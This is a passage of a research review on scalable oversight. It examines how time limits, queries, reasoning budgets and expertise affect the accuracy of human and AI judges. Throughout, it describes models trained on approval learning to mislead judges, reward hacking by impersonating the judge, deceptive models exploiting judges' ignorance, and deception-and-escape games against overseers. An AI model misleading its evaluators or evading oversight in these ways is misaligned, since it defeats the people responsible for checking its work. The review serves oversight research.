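A time curve therefore describes a particular judge paired with a particular model. If a developer measures reviewers' accuracy at three minutes and then trains the model further, the old figure may no longer apply, even with the same reviewers, questions and time limit. In the first reading run, accuracy at three minutes fell from 57.1% to 41.5%. By comparison, raising the limit from 60 to 120 seconds made almost no difference in the pilot by Parrish and colleagues.

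Even before training, these judges did worse than Parrish and colleagues' 90-second judges, who were right at least 62.5% of the time when given only the story. The two experiments differed in their judges, questions and scoring, so the comparison is rough. But reading an argument for a wrong answer may lower a judge's accuracy by more than another 90 seconds can raise it.

Wen and colleagues used a single time limit for each task, so their results can't show whether training slowed judges down or lowered their ceiling, the accuracy they would reach with unlimited time. Wickelgren's equation fits reading poorly, but it can illustrate the difference. In the second reading run, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 51.8%. Suppose judges need 30 seconds before they can do better than guess, and would eventually reach 91%, about the accuracy of QuALITY's untimed readers. If training only slowed them down,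 they would need about 15 minutes to get back to 59.2%. If it only lowered their ceiling, the new ceiling would be 58%, so they couldn't get back to 59.2% even with unlimited time.

More time would probably have exposed some of the deceptions. A judge can find an invented quotation by searching the story, and can catch a bad program by writing more tests. Judges were using nearly all their time, so a longer limit might have helped them more than it would have helped the 90-second judges, most of whom finished early. But a judge who is already persuaded may see no reason to keep checking. A curve fitted to judgments of the starting model also could not have predicted the 58.5% error rate, because accuracy in the equation cannot fall below 50%.

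Wen and colleagues also didn't compare judges of different ability, which they list as a limitation, and they tested only two kinds of task. The models date from 2023 and were small even then. A stronger model might mislead judges more skilfully, but it might also earn approval more easily by being right.

### Was the training realistic?

Chandna and colleagues reran the second reading run with the original code and found that the reward model was never given the story. It received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story. The model in training received only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that 86% to 89% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to settle the question. A model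 in this position can learn to argue well without being able to learn to answer correctly. In the reruns, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the other changes but brought back the missing and shortened stories, the model learned little, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in how much the model learned, but the original pattern also depended on the older model or its prompting.

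In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They add that cutting off long inputs is common in practice. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice and describes its training as standard.

The reply suggests that, in the reading results, a reward model without the story resembles a judge with no time to read any of it. Training against this reward model produced arguments that also fooled people who had the story for three minutes. If the effect is general, the time raters spend during training could affect how accurate later judges are, even those with more time. No one has yet varied raters' time and later judges' time separately.

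The human results still measure how well people judged these particular outputs, but the critique undermines the idea that ordinary RLHF would produce a model like this one. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they reran only one of the three training runs. It was not the run in which judges fell below chance, although that run's reward model also lacked the story. They also found that about a third of the programming problems were cut short during training, but said they would be somewhat surprised if this and a tight limit on program length explained most of the programming result. The rise from 31.3% to 45.7% is therefore the stronger evidence.

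They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related result. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating from evaluators, an increase of 48%, but empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language also became more common.

### Training that makes judging harder or easier

The effect also appears when the judge has all the information it needs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model, which saw each problem and solution in full. The judge approved more and more solutions, while its verdicts became less correlated with whether the answers were correct. The share of correct answers rose at first and then fell. By 60% of the way through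 training, nearly all of the model's solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. Unlike the people in Wen and colleagues' experiment, this judge also did less work as training went on, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Training the model to criticise solutions as well as write them, and showing the judge the criticism, kept the judge's performance stable for much longer.

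Wen and colleagues also trained their models with a reward for actual correctness, and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. The models were right more often, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the other rewards. Judges on the reading task often answered that they were unsure, because the training had not encouraged the model to explain its answers well.

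In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that rewarding only correctness can also make outputs harder to judge. They gave 75 people 45 seconds to check each solution to a grade-school mathematics problem, and collected 15,983 judgments. When a model was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions grew longer as it improved and eventually became largely unintelligible. Judges became less accurate, and they took longer on the solutions they judged correctly.

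Kirchner and colleagues then rewarded the model for solutions that were correct and that a much smaller model also accepted. Between rounds, they retrained the smaller model to tell correct solutions from deliberately misleading ones. With the same 45-second limit, people became faster and more accurate over the rounds, until they judged the solutions about as well as they had judged the starting model's, even though the trained model solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, whose solutions people had judged less well.

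## Judges with ample time but no expertise

In the reading experiments, the story always contained the answer, and judges mainly lacked the time to find it. But someone who knows no chemistry can spend an afternoon on a chemistry answer and still not know whether it is right. For such a judge, the accuracy ceiling may matter more than the time limit.

### Half an hour with a search engine

David Rein and colleagues at New York University built GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) from questions that people should not be able to answer by searching the web. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions, each with four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Two other experts in the same field and three skilled non-experts tried to answer each question. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the experts were right 65%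 of the time and the non-experts 34%, even though the non-experts had unrestricted web access.

In a blog post for NYU, one of GPQA's makers writes that the non-experts spent over 35 minutes per question on average. The budget allowed roughly 20 minutes for each of their answers and 15 for each expert's, but the non-experts worked longer because they were interested and because correct answers earned large bonuses. The experts' 15 minutes is a rough allowance rather than a measured time, but nothing suggests that they outperformed the non-experts by working longer.

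After correcting for guessing, the non-experts scored 12% of the way from chance to perfect, while QuALITY's readers scored 31% of the way in 45 seconds.

The non-experts' 34% after 35 minutes is one point on a time curve, which isn't enough to show where the curve levels off. If they were just slow and would eventually match the experts' 65%, Wickelgren's equation would put them at 48% after two hours and 60% after nearly five, assuming accuracy begins at the chance level of 25% and starts rising immediately. If 34% was already close to their ceiling, five hours would make little difference. The non-experts chose when to stop, and people who stop with a bonus at stake have probably run out of useful things to look up. That makes the low ceiling more likely, though they may just have been tired. The result also applies to questions designed to be hard to answer with a search engine, not to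 science questions in general.

Errors in the answer key can lower the measured ceiling too. The NYU post reports that experts disagreed with the question's writer 35% of the time, and that in a quarter of those cases the expert's own comments showed that the expert had made a mistake. Counting these cases as agreement raises the agreement rate from 65% to 74%. If the questions still in dispute were all faulty, even a perfect judge would score only about 74%, apart from chance matches with the answer key.

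Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page by a company that tests AI models, gives the 34% for non-experts and 65% for experts as results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. At least one of these figures can't be for the subset, because non-experts' accuracy on it can be at most 33%. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a question was included only if the experts answered it correctly and at most one of the three non-experts did.

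AI models have since overtaken the human scores. The highest score Artificial Analysis lists on Diamond is 96.3%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have levelled off near the top. A non-expert would now do far better by accepting every answer from such a model than by spending half an hour on each question, but would then catch none of the model's errors.

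### Twenty minutes to check an AI's answer

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested what people do when they know that the AI is usually right. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language.

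Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, along with a warning that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Participants then searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using other AI tools, and gave a final estimate.

About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw six suggestions from GPT-4 for checking its answer, such as looking up the exact meaning of a Lojban word. The suggestions didn't help. Participants who saw them were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. Accepting every AI answer would have been right 75% of the time. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% of those suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

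Confidence changed much more than this. The average probability that participants assigned to the right answer, calculated on a log-odds scale, rose from about 54% at the start to 79% at the end without the suggestions, and from 54% to 76% with them. Much of this rise could come from growing trust in the AI rather than from learning. If the AI is right three times out of four, anyone who becomes surer of everything it says will on average become surer of the right answer.

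Participants' confidence in the AI's answer rose after the web search even when the answer was wrong. Over the whole procedure, it rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so their checking was of some use. But many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One participant who had found nothing against a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

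The experiment also shows that some judges make little use of extra time. The first 67 participants earned a flat fee per question and were told to spend any time left from their 20 minutes verifying claims in the AI's answer. The other 39 could earn another $15 for each right answer and could go beyond 20 minutes. Few did, and the second group's accuracy was about the same as the first's. The suggestions lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points in the first group and made no clear difference in the second.

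Another ten people did the research without seeing the AI's answer and were also right 73% of the time. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment. Their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 points for people who saw the AI's answers. The smaller spread would make sense if most people who saw the answers mostly copied the same source. The group of ten was small and not randomly assigned, but its best scores show that a non-expert with a search engine can sometimes do much better than 74%.

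In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 192 people each discussed four such questions with GPT-3.5, without web access, for about 7 minutes per question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the AI alone scored 75%. They reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the AI had initially got wrong, and in 20 of those cases the AI supported the right answer during the conversation. But they missed the right answer on roughly 100 of the 576 questions the AI had got right, so they lost more right answers by disagreeing with it than they gained.

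### Answering when sure and deferring otherwise

The 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging. People who questioned a language model did better than the model or unaided people, both on QuALITY and MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test factual knowledge. The later version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses 399 of the MMLU attempts. People who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and people who sent none did best.

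Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. If a judge knows a share k of the answers, and the model is right on a share a of the others, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × a

Suppose a judge knows the answers to 30% of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest. If the model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the judge knows the answer, together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 79%, which is 9 points better than the model alone. If the model is right 95% of the time, they score 96.5%, only 1.5 points better. As models learn what most people know, more of their remaining errors will fall on questions the judge can't answer, so the judge will catch a smaller share of those errors. A deceptive model could also confine its false answers to subjects the judge doesn't know.

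The message counts are weak evidence that people used this strategy. Harder questions probably prompt longer conversations and more wrong answers, which would produce the same pattern. On QuALITY, the number of messages had no significant relation to accuracy. That fits the explanation, because nobody could know the answer to a question about a story they hadn't read.

### Non-programmers judging code

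*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to create a larger gap in expertise. Five judges with no programming experience saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the function would produce. In some cases two AI models debated the answer, and in others a single AI adviser argued for one of the two outputs, chosen at random. Judges could question the models and search the web.

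Each of the two pilots had four questions, ten debates and ten sessions with a single adviser. The first used easy questions and GPT-4 Turbo, and judges were right in 8 of the 10 debates and all 10 adviser sessions. The second used harder questions and Claude 3 Opus, and judges were right in 8 debates and 9 adviser sessions. Ten verdicts are too few for a comparison, since 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 44% to 97%.

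The researchers dropped the project in this form because the dishonest advisers were unconvincing. If judges can see through a lone adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time, the experiment doesn't resemble overseeing a system that can exploit their ignorance. One adviser insisted that the text "Hello world" metaphorically met a condition for sentences beginning with "I". Claude refused to argue for wrong answers when its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and sometimes switched sides on easy questions. Harder questions reduced this problem but also led the honest models to make more mistakes. The researchers therefore don't regard the result as evidence against debate.

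Some judges also needed less expertise than the design assumed. One worked through the computation by hand and reached the answer alone. Given time, a non-programmer can follow a short function step by step, whereas a GPQA question may depend on a concept that takes months to learn. However, a more capable adviser could have invented consistent but false rules for the programming language. Judges could have caught this only by looking up the real rules, and they rarely used the search tool.

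Their high scores are therefore a poor guide to how they would do against a model that argues well for wrong answers. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the judges could program, yet approved 48% of the wrong programs from a model trained to win approval.

### Reviewing an agent's work

Judges can also miss errors that take no specialist knowledge to understand. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an AI agent that browses the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

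The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People caught 39% of wrong results when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of this gap. People who missed an error often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable.

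For the third study, the researchers linked the requirements and assumptions to the agent's full log and screenshots. Each person judged four results with this interface and four with a version of the original. Half the results were wrong. A timer turned red after five minutes, but people could continue.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per verdict | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
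| Time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The 4-point gain in accuracy amounts to two verdicts (37 of 48 correct instead of 35). The averages Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each kind of verdict imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either interface. The two extra correct verdicts came from accepting good results, so the new interface helped people catch errors faster but not catch more of them. People who missed an error were also more confident, which could make them less likely to ask for a second opinion.

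The new interface relied on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the log falsely recorded it as met. People could check on the web, and they took less than four minutes on average, so the timer probably didn't stop most of them from checking. But the study didn't test a longer limit, and some people may have hurried because they could see the clock.

### Where tools and time could still help

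None of these experiments measured a ceiling, because none gave the same judges several long time limits. GPQA and the confirmation-bias experiments suggest that 20 to 35 minutes of searching often leaves a non-expert well short of an expert. The code pilots suggest that time can partly replace expertise when a problem breaks into steps the judge can follow. For other problems, the judge needs better evidence or someone else's knowledge.

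A tool that supplies evidence without a conclusion looks promising. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked crowd workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, focusing on the 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was least sure. Showing people the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% on sentences where its verdict was right. Where its verdict was wrong, they did about as well as without help (64% and 62%). Also showing them its reasoning and verdicts raised their accuracy further where the verdict was right, but significantly lowered it where the verdict was wrong. In Parrish and colleagues' 90-second experiment, too, excerpts alone worked better than excerpts with arguments.

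Practice may raise accuracy too. In a later round with the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Jain and colleagues attribute the rise to experience, but extra time may have contributed. Workers averaged 13 judgments an hour in the later round, down from about 25 in the first, although the later figure includes groups who had the AI's material to read. In the later round, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the fact-checker's full output with its confidence made people less accurate.

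Non-experts can also improve accuracy by deciding the cases where the AI is unsure. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when it was confident and otherwise used the majority verdict of people who had seen its evidence. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The method relies on the AI's confidence predicting its errors, which a deceptive model could undermine.

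People could also do their research before they see the AI's answer. In the confirmation-bias experiment, people working without the AI were right 73% of the time and the AI was right 75% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 62% of the questions and be right on 89% of those, and an expert could settle the questions they disagreed on. Both probably get many of the same hard questions wrong, so their accuracy when they agree would be lower than 89%, but disagreement would at least show where to spend an expert's time.

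Experts who can't answer a question may still know that one of the options is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such partial judgments to estimate an AI's accuracy on problems that span several specialities. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the AI is wrong, the expert will rule out its answer a third of the time. So if experts rule out the AI's answer on 5% of questions, the AI is wrong on about 15%.

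## AI judges given more queries or more reasoning

Testing human judges across a full range of time limits is expensive, and people can't come fresh to a second question about the same story. AI judges avoid both problems. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) collected 64,824 judgments for each model and setting tested, which would take a person 810 hours at 45 seconds each. An AI judge can also start every session with no memory of the last one, so it can decide the same cases under every limit, and differences between cases don't distort the comparison.

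Time is a poor measure of an AI judge's effort because the judge's speed depends on the hardware. Experimenters instead use measures such as the number of queries (facts the judge may check) or reasoning tokens (the words and word fragments a model writes while working towards its answer).

### Debates about invented worlds

A 2026 experiment varied the number of queries. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-length descriptions of three invented continents, so that no judge could know the facts beforehand. There were 106 questions, such as whether a blockade had left one state economically stronger or weaker than its rival. Each had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one.

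Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. Both debaters had the description, and one argued for the wrong answer. The judge, either the 70B model or an older Llama model with 8 billion parameters, read the debate but not the description. It could then ask a fact-checker, another copy of the 70B model, whether the description supported a particular claim, and the fact-checker could answer yes, no or "not addressed".

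The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, which is the judge's error rate. The last row covers only 39 debates.

| Queries allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The 70B judge was wrong in only 6 of the 318 debates with no queries, 28 with one query and 30 with two. It made fewer errors with five queries than with two, so someone who tested only those two settings would conclude that checking facts makes this judge better, while a test of only zero and two would lead to the opposite conclusion. Experiments on people that compare two or three neighbouring time limits could mislead in the same way.

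The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without queries but wrongly with them, and found two main causes. In about 60% of the 70B judge's cases, the judge checked a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the fact-checker rejected it. In one such case, the judge asked whether the text said that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text said only that it had been paid, so the fact-checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered no. In about 80% of the 8B judge's cases, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, the fact-checker confirmed it, and the judge took this as support for the wrong answer.

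A better fact-checker might remove the first problem, but probably not the whole rise in errors. The 70B judge made at least 22 new errors with one query. If 40% of them had nothing to do with the fact-checker, about 9 new errors would remain, enough to more than double the original 6. The second problem is more general, since a dishonest debater could fill its speeches with true statements that don't matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a judge needs to read only a few bits of a debate, but this is the minimum number that suffices, so the result holds only if the judge reads the right ones.

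The size of the effect is uncertain. If all three debates on a question always ended the same way, the 70B judge's rise from 6 errors to 28 would mean only a rise from 2 questions to about 9, which is much weaker evidence. The 8B judge made only 9 more errors with one query than with none, which could easily be luck. The 70B judge also made so few errors without queries that queries could prevent only a few, although the 8B judge made 59 errors without queries and did no better with them.

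The perfect score at 20 queries is compatible with no improvement over five queries. A judge with a true error rate p gets 39 debates right in a row with probability (1 − p)^39. That probability is 12% at the 5.3% error rate measured with five queries, and it stays above 5% until p reaches 7.4%. The 8B judge has no figure for 20 queries because it ran out of room for text when it asked many questions.

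Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also found that additional questioning and argument can make little difference. Their judges saw a full programming or logic problem and a stronger model's answer. In a preliminary test, letting the judge question the debaters had no significant effect on accuracy. Removing the debaters' rebuttals made no measurable difference either. A critic's first speech helped in three of the five model pairings. In the other two, judges became much less likely to check the answer themselves after a critic had spoken, and debate did not help.

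### A reviewer that believes errors are rare

In those debates, the experimenter set the number of queries, but reviewers at work usually decide for themselves how much to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) analyses how that decision depends on the error rate they expect.

In Lijo's model, a reviewer who checks for V minutes misses an existing error with probability e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. This is Wickelgren's exponential curve without the minimum time. Suppose κ is 5 minutes, correcting an error takes 10 minutes, and a missed error leads to 600 minutes of lost time later. Finding an error then saves 590 minutes, so another minute of checking is worthwhile while the chance that an error remains undetected is above 5/590, or 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should check each one for 12.3 minutes. If 1% do, 50 seconds is enough.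 In both cases 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after checking, so a more reliable AI saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate.

A reviewer who expects 1% of drafts to contain an error when 10% do will stop after 50 seconds, and 8.5% of the drafts will go out with an error. An AI with a good record could therefore weaken oversight without becoming harder to judge, because reviewers would spend less time checking its work.

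Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and collected no data on people. The reviewer checked short financial briefs that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. Each brief contained either no error or one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. The experiment took 540 sessions and would have cost about $9 at list prices.

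In the first part, Lijo fixed the number of lookups and used 25 faulty drafts at each setting. The reviewer corrected none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The reviewer chose its first lookup well, since a random one would have found the faulty line only 15% of the time. After that, each lookup added 8 or 9 points on average, much as in a line-by-line search. An exponential curve fitted somewhat better than a straight line, but with 25 drafts per setting the 48% could be off by 20 points either way. Unlike in the debates, more checking clearly helped. The lookups gave the reviewer correct figures that could show whether a line was wrong, and no opponent was trying to distract it.

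In the second part, the reviewer chose how many lookups to make. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours lost, so checking all nine lines saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the average number of lookups rose smoothly as the rate increased, but 96% of the reviews made either no lookups or all nine. An average over many judges or cases can therefore change gradually even if every judge switches abruptly between two methods. The hurried readers of QuALITY may also have switched methods, searching for keywords instead of reading the story.

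For the third part, Lijo ran the reviewer under three sets of instructions on 40 drafts, 12 of which contained an error.

| What Lijo told the reviewer | Reviews with no lookups | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of drafts contain an error (true) | 0 of 40 | 0 of 12 |
| 3% contain an error | 29 of 40 | 9 of 12 |
| 3%, but treat such claims as unverified | at least 26 of 40 | 7 of 12 |

The reviewer corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line exposing it, and all 16 missed errors came from reviews where it never looked at such a line. The false figure made the reviewer check less, but didn't make it more willing to accept what it found. The warning helped little, as in 26 reviews the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

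People may make a different mistake. In the confirmation-bias experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants spent time searching but often took a fruitless search as evidence that the AI was right. Lijo's reviewer had no similarly ambiguous result to misread, because a financial figure either matches the accounts or doesn't. Lijo's experiment also tested only one model, which may have been responding to the costs in its instructions rather than showing a general habit.

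### More reasoning about the same evidence

A judge can also spend more effort on information it already has. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges to find the first mistaken step, if any, in 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, which averaged about 7.6 steps each.

They varied how the judge checked each solution, without limiting tokens. The judge read the whole solution once, read it eight times and took a majority vote, or examined every step separately, which takes about as many passes as the vote. They also combined separate steps with voting, which takes around 60 passes if each step gets eight votes. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and fall when a judge misses a mistake, puts it in the wrong place or reports one in a correct solution.

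| Judge | Whole solution, once | Whole solution, eight votes | Each step separately | Each step, with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ 32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

More effort helped every judge, but with diminishing returns. For the larger DeepSeek model, the first six or seven extra passes added 3.1 points and the next 50 or so added 4.2. The three 32B models started almost 25 points apart and finished within a point of each other, which suggests they were approaching similar limits. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 in a single pass, so using a better judge helped more than giving these judges dozens of extra passes.

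The two DeepSeek models show roughly how much extra effort can make up for lower ability. With about 60 passes, the 7B model nearly matched what the 32B model achieved in one. If each pass is equally long and the computing it requires is proportional to model size, the smaller model needed about 13 times as much computing.

Kim and colleagues write that performance improves "monotonically" with reasoning tokens, so it never falls. This is true of the averages but not of every set of problems. On the easiest set, the larger DeepSeek model scored 83.9 in one pass, 82.2 with eight votes, 80.3 when it judged each step separately, and 86.6 with both. False alarms may explain some of the drop, because a judge that wrongly rejects 3% of sound steps will reject about 21% of sound solutions with 7.6 steps. Judging steps separately is also a different method, so the gains don't come purely from more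 reasoning.

Careful judging also made up for having fewer answers to choose from. When the larger DeepSeek model used its most thorough method to pick the best of eight answers, its choices averaged 52.0% across seven sets of problems. The best average from the quicker judges was 50.6%, with 64 answers to choose from. This result gives some support to Shlegeris's suggestion that developers might do better with fewer, more expensive judgments, although it comes from selecting answers rather than training a model.

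*PlaylistEval* (2026) comes closer to a time curve because it varied only the reasoning setting of one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, in judging very long video material. Accuracy was 51.7% at the minimal setting, 59.2% at low, 59.5% at medium and 59.7% at high. The first 670 or so extra output tokens added 7.5 points, and the next 900 added half a point. This looks like Wickelgren's curve, with a ceiling near 60%, below human accuracy. The main difficulty was finding the relevant evidence, and more reasoning did little to help with that.

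How much reasoning helps depends on the task. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which concerns omissions in AI-written clinical notes, the score with the same instructions was 0.669 with high reasoning effort and 0.546 with none. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), cutting the effort from the default to low changed accuracy from 96.5% to 96.4%. The judges were nearly perfect on the easy cases, but the setting made almost no difference even on ambiguous ones, where they were right about 64% of the time.

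Two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps judges in mathematics. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning helped judges most in mathematics and programming, and sometimes hurt in areas such as safety and general knowledge. Laddha and colleagues tested judges with limits of 10 and 8,192 tokens per verdict. On mathematics, 8 of 13 judges did better with the short limit, while on general tasks 8 of 13 did better with the long one. The results probably differ because Laddha and colleagues gave their judges the correct answer, while Zhang and colleagues' judges had to compare two responses without one. A judge that has the correct answer only needs to check whether two answers match, so extra reasoning mostly adds chances to make a mistake.

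Zhang and colleagues also found cases where reasoning led a judge to consider things that had no bearing on the question, much as the 8B debate judge gave weight to irrelevant facts. Models that solve problems can also lose accuracy when they reason for longer. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then declined. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that the decline begins at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones. A judge's best reasoning budget may also be larger for harder cases, so a curve averaged over easy and hard cases could hide both peaks.

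### How closely tokens and queries resemble minutes

Models tend to write more on questions that take people longer. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, describe an earlier study by de Varda and colleagues that compared the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with people's response times. Within a task, the average correlation was 0.57, which leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Between the averages for different tasks, it was 0.97. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a similar link after adjusting for question length, but *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, found no general correspondence.

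These correlations concern time used, not time allowed. They show that some of the same questions are hard for both people and models. They don't show that another 1,000 tokens would help a model as much as another minute would help a person. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a study of content moderation decisions, also cautions that such correlations don't show that people and models reason in the same way.

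A model's effort setting is closer to a time limit. Hu and Wang tried low, medium and high effort on two of OpenAI's open models and found that the length of the reasoning changed only modestly, and hardly at all on arithmetic. They conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit, while training determines how much the model writes on each question. Similarly, most of Parrish and colleagues' judges finished before their 90-second limit. Experimenters testing whether more reasoning helps therefore have to check that the model did reason more.

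Limiting a judge's reasoning tokens is a poor substitute for the time limits in the QuALITY experiments. Those readers ran short of time to read, whereas a language model takes in the whole story before it begins to reason, however small its token budget. Limiting queries is a closer substitute because it restricts how much of the evidence the judge sees. But a query doesn't correspond to a fixed number of minutes. Lijo's figure of 3 minutes per lookup was part of the instructions, not a measurement, and a person might find a line in a company's accounts in 20 seconds or spend 20 minutes checking a doubtful claim.

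None of these experiments gave people and AI judges the same cases under comparable limits. Lijo's briefs would suit such a test because people could look up the same nine lines as the model while the experimenter recorded their lookups and how long they took. If people's accuracy rose with lookups as the model's did, researchers could use cheap experiments on AI judges to choose which time limits to test on people.

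## Oversight success plotted against Elo gaps

Extra queries and reasoning tokens change how much work a judge does. An experimenter can change the judge's ability by swapping one model for another, and a list of rated models offers many gaps in ability to test. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using 14 language models in four games where one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it. They then predicted how often oversight would succeed at larger gaps than they had measured.

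### Two ratings for every model

Engels and colleagues call the overseer the Guard and its opponent the Houdini. They had 14 models play one another in both roles and recorded the results in a table of 196 cells, with a row for each overseer and a column for each opponent. Each cell gives the share of games the overseer won.

They then fitted two ratings to each model, one as overseer and one as opponent. The overseer's chance of winning follows the Elo formula, applied to the difference between its overseer rating and the other model's opponent rating. They chose the ratings that make the whole table of win rates most likely. Reducing 196 win rates to 28 ratings reduces the effect of luck but hides any pair of models whose results depart from the general pattern.

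These ratings apply to only one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used each model's Chatbot Arena rating, which is based on visitors' votes. The Arena ratings ranged from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for a version of ChatGPT-4o. By the Elo formula, that 274-point gap means visitors would prefer the top model's reply to the bottom model's about 83% of the time.

### A slope between two plateaus

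Plotting the game ratings against general ability gives one line for overseers and one for opponents. Engels and colleagues expected each line to have three parts, where g is a model's general rating:

game rating = E₁ if g is g₁ or less

game rating = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂

game rating = E₂ if g is g₂ or more

Below g₁, a model is too weak to play properly, and a little more ability makes no difference. Above g₂, it already plays as well as possible. Its game rating is E₁ on the lower plateau and E₂ on the upper one. Between them, the slope α = (E₂ − E₁)/(g₂ − g₁) is the number of game points it gains for each general point.

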